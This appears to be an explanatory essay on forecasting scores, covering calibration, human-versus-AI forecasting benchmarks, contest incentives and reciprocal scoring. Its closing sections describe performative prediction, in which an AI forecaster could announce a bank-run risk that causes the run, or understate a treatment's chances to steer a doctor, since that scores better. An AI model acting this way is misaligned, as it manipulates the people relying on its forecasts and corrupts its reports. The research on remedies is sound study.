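Some people keep their own track records, which is especially common among rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning under uncertainty. PredictionBook, a website launched in 2008, let users record a prediction with a probability, later mark whether it came true, and see a graph of their calibration. Fatebook, a newer tool, does the same and also works inside chat programs.

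The blogger Scott Alexander published lists of predictions for most years from 2014 and graded them afterwards, comparing each confidence level with the share of predictions at that level that came true. This comparison shows calibration but not resolution, and he chose the questions himself. The result for the 50% group is close to meaningless, because reversing the wording of a 50% prediction turns a hit into a miss without changing the forecast.

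*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) lists ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, five at about 80% and five at about 20%. A perfectly calibrated author would expect four of the first five to come true and one of the second five. Exactly that result would occur only one time in six even if the questions were independent, and they aren't, because a fast year for AI would push all ten the same way.

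In 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested whether practice improves calibration by having people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each one. Calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback, but the improvement carried over only modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others. The Good Judgment Project's tutorial is more encouraging because it improved forecasts of real events, though it also taught skills other than calibration, such as using base rates. A short course with feedback seems worth taking, but there is less reason to expect much from months of trivia quizzes.

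### How much luck a short record contains

A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent forecasts at 90% will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. Someone whose "90%" forecasts come true only 70% of the time will get nine or ten right about 15% of the time. Ten forecasts therefore can't reliably distinguish these two people, though a hundred usually can.

Ranking forecasters reliably can take hundreds of forecasts. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) discusses luck and skill using a contest run by the mathematics department at the University of York, in which people give probabilities of a win, draw or loss for each match in big football tournaments. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 104 matches at the 2026 World Cup was a coin toss. If one forecaster gave heads a 50% chance every time and another gave it 60%, the second would have finished with the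 better Brier score about one time in seven. It would take about 400 matches for the first forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

### Comparing people who answered different questions

Comparing forecasters by their raw average scores is unfair when they choose their own questions. Someone who always says 80% about events with a 95% chance will average a Brier score of 0.07, which is better than the 0.25 averaged by someone who correctly says 50% for fair coin tosses.

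Metaculus publishes two scores that go some way towards solving this, both built on the log score. For yes/no questions, the baseline score is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability given to what happened. This compares the forecaster with someone who says 50%. It doesn't adjust for difficulty, so an honest forecaster with perfect information expects +71 on a question with a 95% chance and only +3 on one with a 60% chance.

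The peer score compares people who answered the same question. It is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of the others, using natural logarithms.

| Forecaster | Probability of "yes" | Peer score if yes | Peer score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 80% | +49.0 | −89.6 |
| Tom | 60% | +5.9 | +14.4 |
| Priya | 40% | −54.9 | +75.2 |

If the bill passes, Ines's log score is −0.22 and the other two forecasters average −0.71, so her peer score is 0.49. The three peer scores always sum to zero. Subtracting the others' average doesn't change Ines's incentive to be honest, because her own forecast doesn't affect that average.

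Peer scores handle hard questions well because a surprising outcome lowers everyone's underlying score, but the same forecasts get higher peer scores against weak opponents than against strong ones. Metaculus notes that its community prediction, a median of users' forecasts weighted toward recent ones, tends to have a positive peer score because it beats most of the individual forecasters who contribute to it.

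Timing also affects scores, because an election is much easier to forecast the night before than six months ahead. A site that scored only final forecasts would reward people for waiting, so Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open. In its example, a forecaster skips the first day of a five-day question, then forecasts 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. The 70% forecast still stands on the fourth day. The answer is yes, so the daily baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. Averaging is more complicated for questions that settle early.

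IARPA's tournament also averaged daily scores, first within each question and then across questions. Pooling all the days instead would have given longer questions more weight. If a team averaged 0.40 on a ten-day question and 0.10 on a 300-day question, pooling would give 0.11, while IARPA's method would give 0.25.

### ForecastBench and the question of parity

Comparisons between people and AI systems have all of these problems. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, asks 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms. The other half, such as whether an inflation measure will rise, come from templates applied to data series. In the original study, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), expert forecasters beat the best model.

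The humans answered their questions once, in July 2024, and newer models answer different ones. To compare the two groups, the institute adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* For questions from prediction platforms, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. If the market price was 90% and the event didn't happen, the market's score is 0.81. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.64, which gives an adjusted score of 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17. For data questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question and the skill of each forecaster together, using the questions that forecasters have in common.

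In July 2026 the institute announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on the platform questions.

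A high p-value shows only that the data are compatible with a tie. The institute itself notes that the confidence intervals overlap a great deal, that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that the comparison with a 2024 panel becomes less reliable over time. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the panel worked largely alone and hardly updated its forecasts, while superforecasters do best in teams. Its earlier post, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, says the panel answered many questions under severe time pressure, with about eight people on each question. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but the Good Judgment Project's experiments support the point about teams. A reader of the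 institute's 2025 results made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd favours the humans. The test compares AI systems with a hurried panel that was better than a typical lone superforecaster but probably worse than a good team.

### Market prices in the prompt

The other objection is that forecasters may copy the market, because ForecastBench shows them a recent market price for each platform question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

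A pseudonymous reanalysis, *The Copier Line* by Dominus (2026), estimates what copying is worth. It uses the institute's Brier Index, which is

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50%, and one with perfect foresight gets 100%. In August 2026, anyone who submitted the price shown would have scored about 70.9% on platform questions. About three quarters of leaderboard entries did no better than that. The superforecasters scored 75.6% and Cassi's system scored 76.6%. The institute's own test models had a median of 51.5% without the price in the prompt and 68.1% with it, so most of their apparent skill came from the price.

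This doesn't explain away the tie at the top, since the human panel saw prices too and Cassi's system beat the copier by more than the humans did. But the humans' margin over the copier was measured on only 57 settled platform questions, which supply half of the panel's overall score. Dominus also found that, after allowing for the 527 entries tested, neither the humans nor Cassi's system clearly beat the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price was a demanding standard because it was ten days newer than the one in the prompt.

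For a single forecast, the Brier Index equals 1 − |q − y|, the absolute-loss rule, which rewards people for saying 0% or 100%. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first claimed in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the index was strictly proper, but corrected this in March 2026 after readers objected. Their calculations show that with ten independent questions, the best report is already very close to the honest one.

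The transformation doesn't change the rankings because the institute averages the Brier scores before transforming the average. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 100%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.30, which convert to 54% and 45%, so the honest forecaster ranks higher. If the institute had converted each question's score separately and then averaged the results, the expected averages would have been 58% and 70%, and the overconfident forecaster would have ranked higher.

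Index values from different dates also aren't comparable. The superforecasters' index on platform questions fell from 80.3% in April 2026 to 75.6% in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. It fell because the pool of settled questions had become harder, and the institute adds the pool's average difficulty back in before taking the square root.

### Professionals against bots on the same questions

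Metaculus avoids most of these adjustments by having a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions each season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points a question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

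The points are on the scale of the peer score, so a lead of 0.26 is like giving the right answer 50.1% when the opponent gives it 50%. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points, which is like 61% against 50%. Their lead was already down to 1.25 points in spring 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots.

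The best individual humans still did better than the best individual bots in the summer, taking the top four places. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup in August. The Cup is a separate contest open to everyone. Together with the ForecastBench results, these results make it likely that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as strong human forecasters on typical short-term questions.

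That record may not carry over to other kinds of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, than on ordinary ones. He also reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by the end of the year, and it then solved one. One miss at 5% is weak evidence against a forecaster, but repeated misses in the same direction are a good reason to discount that forecaster's probabilities on the subject, however well they score elsewhere.

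## When a proper score no longer secures honest forecasts

People who enter forecasting contests usually want to finish near the top, which isn't the same as wanting the best expected score. Suppose 101 people enter a contest with one yes/no question, and the lowest Brier score wins. A hundred of them forecast 60%, and the last entrant also believes the probability is 60%. Reporting that belief would create a 101-way tie, with about a 1% chance of the prize. If the entrant reports 61% instead, the chance of winning outright rises to 60%, by the entrant's own estimate, and the expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001. Adding more questions doesn't remove this incentive, because the entrant can copy the others on every question but one.

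Some contestants do think this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Landgraf modelled both the games and the other entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

The leader of a forecasting contest may prefer to hedge. Suppose Ana is 0.05 ahead of Ben in total Brier score with one question left. She thinks the probability of a yes is 90% and expects Ben to say 60%. If she says 90%, she loses the contest if the answer is no. If she copies his 60%, she is certain to win. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the best forecaster can gain by hedging however many events there are, although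 many people assume that this incentive fades as a contest gets longer. They also show that two contestants will be roughly honest if they are unsure enough about each other's skill and about the outcomes.

### Lotteries and shared prizes

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. With one yes/no question and the other entries held fixed, a forecast can win whichever answer is correct, only if the answer is yes, only if it is no, or never. There are infinitely many probabilities to report but only these four possible results, so some dishonest reports must do as well as honest ones.

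Their solution is a lottery. With n entrants, each one's chance of winning is

(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. The chances always add up to 1, and as with the peer score, subtracting the others' average leaves honesty the best policy. In the contest with 101 entrants, the last one now has a 0.99% chance by saying 60% and a 0.98% chance by saying 70%.

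The drawback is that skill hardly affects who wins. Nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster would win this contest less than 2% of the time. A second version runs a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, but the contest may need to be very long. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *WOMAC* that the number of questions needed grows in proportion to n log n, compared with log n for an ordinary contest with honest entrants. They knew of no meaningful competition that had used the lotteries.

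Srinivasan and colleagues propose grading each entrant against a weighted combination of the other entrants' forecasts, with weights chosen after the event to fit the outcomes. Someone who said 6% about an event with a 5% chance then loses little if it happens. On real forecasting data, this method predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scoring did. But they don't prove that it makes honesty optimal, so it is more convincing as a way to find good forecasters than to keep them honest.

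Metaculus instead divides its tournament prizes among forecasters. It adds up each forecaster's peer scores, which measure how much better they did than others on the same questions, and pays in proportion to the square of the total. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus calls this method "essentially proper" when there are enough independent questions.

Squaring rewards luck as well as skill, because the expected square of a total is the square of its average plus its variance. If a forecaster expects to gain 5 points a question, with a standard deviation of 40, the expected square after 100 questions is 250,000 from skill plus 160,000 from variance, ignoring the rule about negative totals. After 1,000 questions it is 25 million plus 1.6 million, so there is much less to gain from taking risks. Longer tournaments reduce the incentive to take risks only for forecasters with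 an edge over the others. If all the entrants made identical forecasts, every peer score would be zero, and an entrant could win money only by reporting something different, even in a long tournament.

### Questions that can settle early only as yes

The question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can settle as yes at any time before then, but not as no until 2030. This is a problem for sites that average a forecaster's score over the time a question is open.

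Suppose a question runs for two years. The event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first year and a 20% chance of happening at the end of the second, so an honest forecast at the start is 40%. If the site averages scores only over the time before the question settles, the first year's forecast counts fully when the event happens early and counts half otherwise. Its expected weight is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 on yes and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on no. These weights are equal, so the best first-year forecast is 50%.

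Metaculus fixes this by always averaging over the full scheduled period and counting the days after an early settlement as zero. The first year's forecast then has a weight of one half whatever happens, and the best report is again 40%. But correct forecasters can get surprisingly small scores. Someone who said 90% would have a baseline score of +85 for the first year, but only +42 after averaging in a zero for the second year.

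This correction doesn't make an unfinished set of questions representative. If a site has a hundred questions about whether something will happen before 2030, all those settled by 2027 will have settled as yes. Someone who always says 90% will look excellent until the rest settle.

### Questions that settle too late or never

Scores can't motivate forecasts of human extinction in the usual way, because nobody will be around to collect a reward if it happens. Someone who believes the risk is 5% but expects to be paid only if humanity survives does best by saying 0%. Rewards are also a weak incentive on questions that take decades to resolve. At an interest rate of 5%, a $100 prize paid in 2100 is worth less than $3 today.

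In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) suggest paying people to predict other forecasters' forecasts. The organiser recruits people with strong track records, splits them into two separate teams, and rewards each person for being close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report its best estimate, the best response is to do the same.

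But other patterns of behavior are also stable. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one person who is known to work hard regardless. If the others also believe that careful research would lead everyone to the same number, research becomes their best strategy.

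They tested the idea in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID cases. One group competed for prizes based on Brier scoring, another competed to be closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group received no reward for accuracy. The table shows the median error in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, so lower is better.

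| Group | Error of central estimate | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The reciprocal and Brier groups did not differ significantly on the central estimate (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. The Brier group did better on the wider measure (p = 0.03), which isn't proper. It adds up the squared distances from the outcome to each of the five percentiles, so it rewards ranges that are too narrow. Members of the Brier group also had to finish in the top five to win a prize, so they had the contest incentives described above. The experiment is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but it only used questions that settled within weeks and had plenty of public data.

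### Agreement is not truth

An obvious objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for agreeing. A forecaster who believes a risk is 10%, but expects the other team to say 2%, can expect a better score by reporting 2%. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss useful information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a relevant article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams are therefore more likely to find obscure facts, but their size doesn't help if both teams share a mistaken way of thinking.

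In their second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID. The teams never communicated, yet their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths, which could be checked later. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The policy rankings may still have been good, but agreement between the teams can't establish that.

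The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions whose outcomes were too distant to score normally. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants gave their own probabilities and predicted those of others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups' forecasts changed little over four months of discussion.

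Reciprocal scoring can't settle this dispute because the rewarded answer depends on which panel the organiser chooses. A forecaster paid to match the experts should say 3%, and one paid to match the superforecasters should say 0.38%.

### Judging people on nearer questions

An alternative is to trust the long-range forecasts of people who do well on short-range ones, such as superforecasters. In a forecasting tournament on existential risk, superforecasters and experts had similar overall accuracy on the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025, but they differed on AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on four measures of AI progress, while experts gave 24.6%. For example, superforecasters gave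 a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

That is some reason to prefer the experts on AI, but they may have expected more change of every kind. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts more so. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Another problem is that the Olympiad question could settle by 2025 only if AI succeeded, though this doesn't affect the other three measures, which were benchmark scores.

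The institute found almost no correlation between individuals' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. Skill could still matter for long-range forecasts, since thirty-eight questions measure individual skill poorly, and even a perfect measure would only show what skilled people believe. For now, the short-range results do little to help us choose between 3% and 0.38%.

More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Questions like this, on which the two groups disagree and which resolve fairly soon, seem more useful than a general test of accuracy.

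### What would happen if

No outcome directly settles a question about a policy's effect, because a country either adopts the policy or doesn't. Forecasters can predict how many people will die if the government mandates masks and how many will die if it doesn't, and an organiser can score whichever forecast applies. But the difference between the two forecasts isn't the effect of the mandate, because governments are more likely to mandate masks when many people are dying. An honest forecaster could therefore predict more deaths with a mandate while believing that mandates save lives.

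AI systems can answer such questions cheaply, but nobody yet knows how well. Alexander reported in November 2026 that specialists at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought AI worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and wouldn't say whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. For causal questions, an AI could make forecasts for many combinations of background conditions and compare cases that differ only in the policy. At least one company tries something like this, but Alexander says there are no studies of how well it works.

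The institute is testing causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times, which reveals the true effect of that decision. The result will help show whether AI systems understand the difference between conditional and causal questions, but it will show less about what they know about real policies.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

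Suppose a widely trusted AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces 10%, depositors stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it announces 95%, they rush to withdraw and the chance becomes 95%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the first and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. The expected log loss is 0.33 for the first and 0.20 for the second. An AI that chose its forecasts to minimize either expected score would announce 95% and probably cause a run.

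Researchers call this performative prediction. Training on past events doesn't directly reward it, because those outcomes are already fixed. But Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that it could still arise if an AI compares possible forecasts by their expected scores, or if competition favours systems whose published forecasts score well.

When a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score may be inaccurate. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 30% plus half of whatever probability the AI announces. The only accurate announcement is 60%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.24. Announcing 100% raises the true chance to 80% and gives a lower, and therefore better, expected score of 0.20, even though it overstates the risk by 20 percentage points.

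Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this problem affects every strictly proper rule. For each rule, there are situations with exactly one accurate forecast where a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. This is because a small error lowers a proper score very little, and the forecaster can easily gain more by making the outcome slightly more predictable.

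Suppose that, for a yes/no question under the Brier score, raising the forecast by one point changes the true chance by at most a points. The best-scoring forecast then differs from the true chance by at most a times the forecast's distance from 50%. If a is 0.2, the error can't exceed 10 points.

For yes/no questions, other proper rules can make the error as small as the designer likes, but they have to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A designer might have to offer millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. When several forecasts would be accurate, the rule still favours the highest or the lowest of them. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

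### Removing the reward for influence

One remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody reads before the outcome is known. In a version that Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed in 2017, a random device hides a small share of the AI's forecasts until then, and only these count towards its score. People can read the others, but the AI gains nothing by using them to influence anyone. However, every forecast then describes what would happen if nobody read it. That is enough when forecasting an earthquake, but a regulator deciding whether to publish a warning about a bank also needs to know what effect the warning would have.

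Oesterheld and colleagues discuss changing the training method instead. The developer observes the chance that results from a forecast, treats it as fixed, and trains the AI to match it. This removes the reward for steering. In the example where the only accurate forecast is 60%, an AI that starts at 100% would move to 80%, then 70%, then 65%, and settle at 60%. In the bank example with two accurate forecasts, however, the AI could still end up at 95%, depending on where it started.

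Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast, but this gives the forecaster a new way to manipulate the decision. Suppose treatment A has a 50% chance of success and treatment B 25%, and a doctor picks the treatment to which an AI gives the better forecast. If the AI is honest, the doctor picks A and the AI's expected log score is −0.69. If it says instead that A has a 20% chance, the doctor picks B and the AI's expected score improves to −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

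Hudson solves this by using two AIs and giving each one its own score minus the other's. Choosing the more predictable treatment raises both scores equally, so neither gains. For each treatment, the doctor believes the more favourable forecast. If both AIs say 20% for A, either can switch to the honest 50%, get A chosen and expect to outscore the other by 0.22. If one exaggerates B's chances, the doctor may pick B, but the other AI can outscore it by forecasting B honestly. Hudson proves that honesty about the best action is the only stable result, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring achieves it.

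The proof assumes that both AIs know the true probabilities. If one knows more than the other, it could gain by steering the doctor towards the treatment where its advantage is greatest, even if that treatment is worse. The method also gives only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes, unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random.

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training deliberately let the model benefit from influencing decisions. With ordinary scoring, the model learned to steer towards predictable actions, its forecasts across all actions became less accurate, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, forecast accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. The competing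 forecasts differed slightly in one version, so the method can tolerate some disagreement. However, the simulation is far simpler than a bank run or a medical decision.
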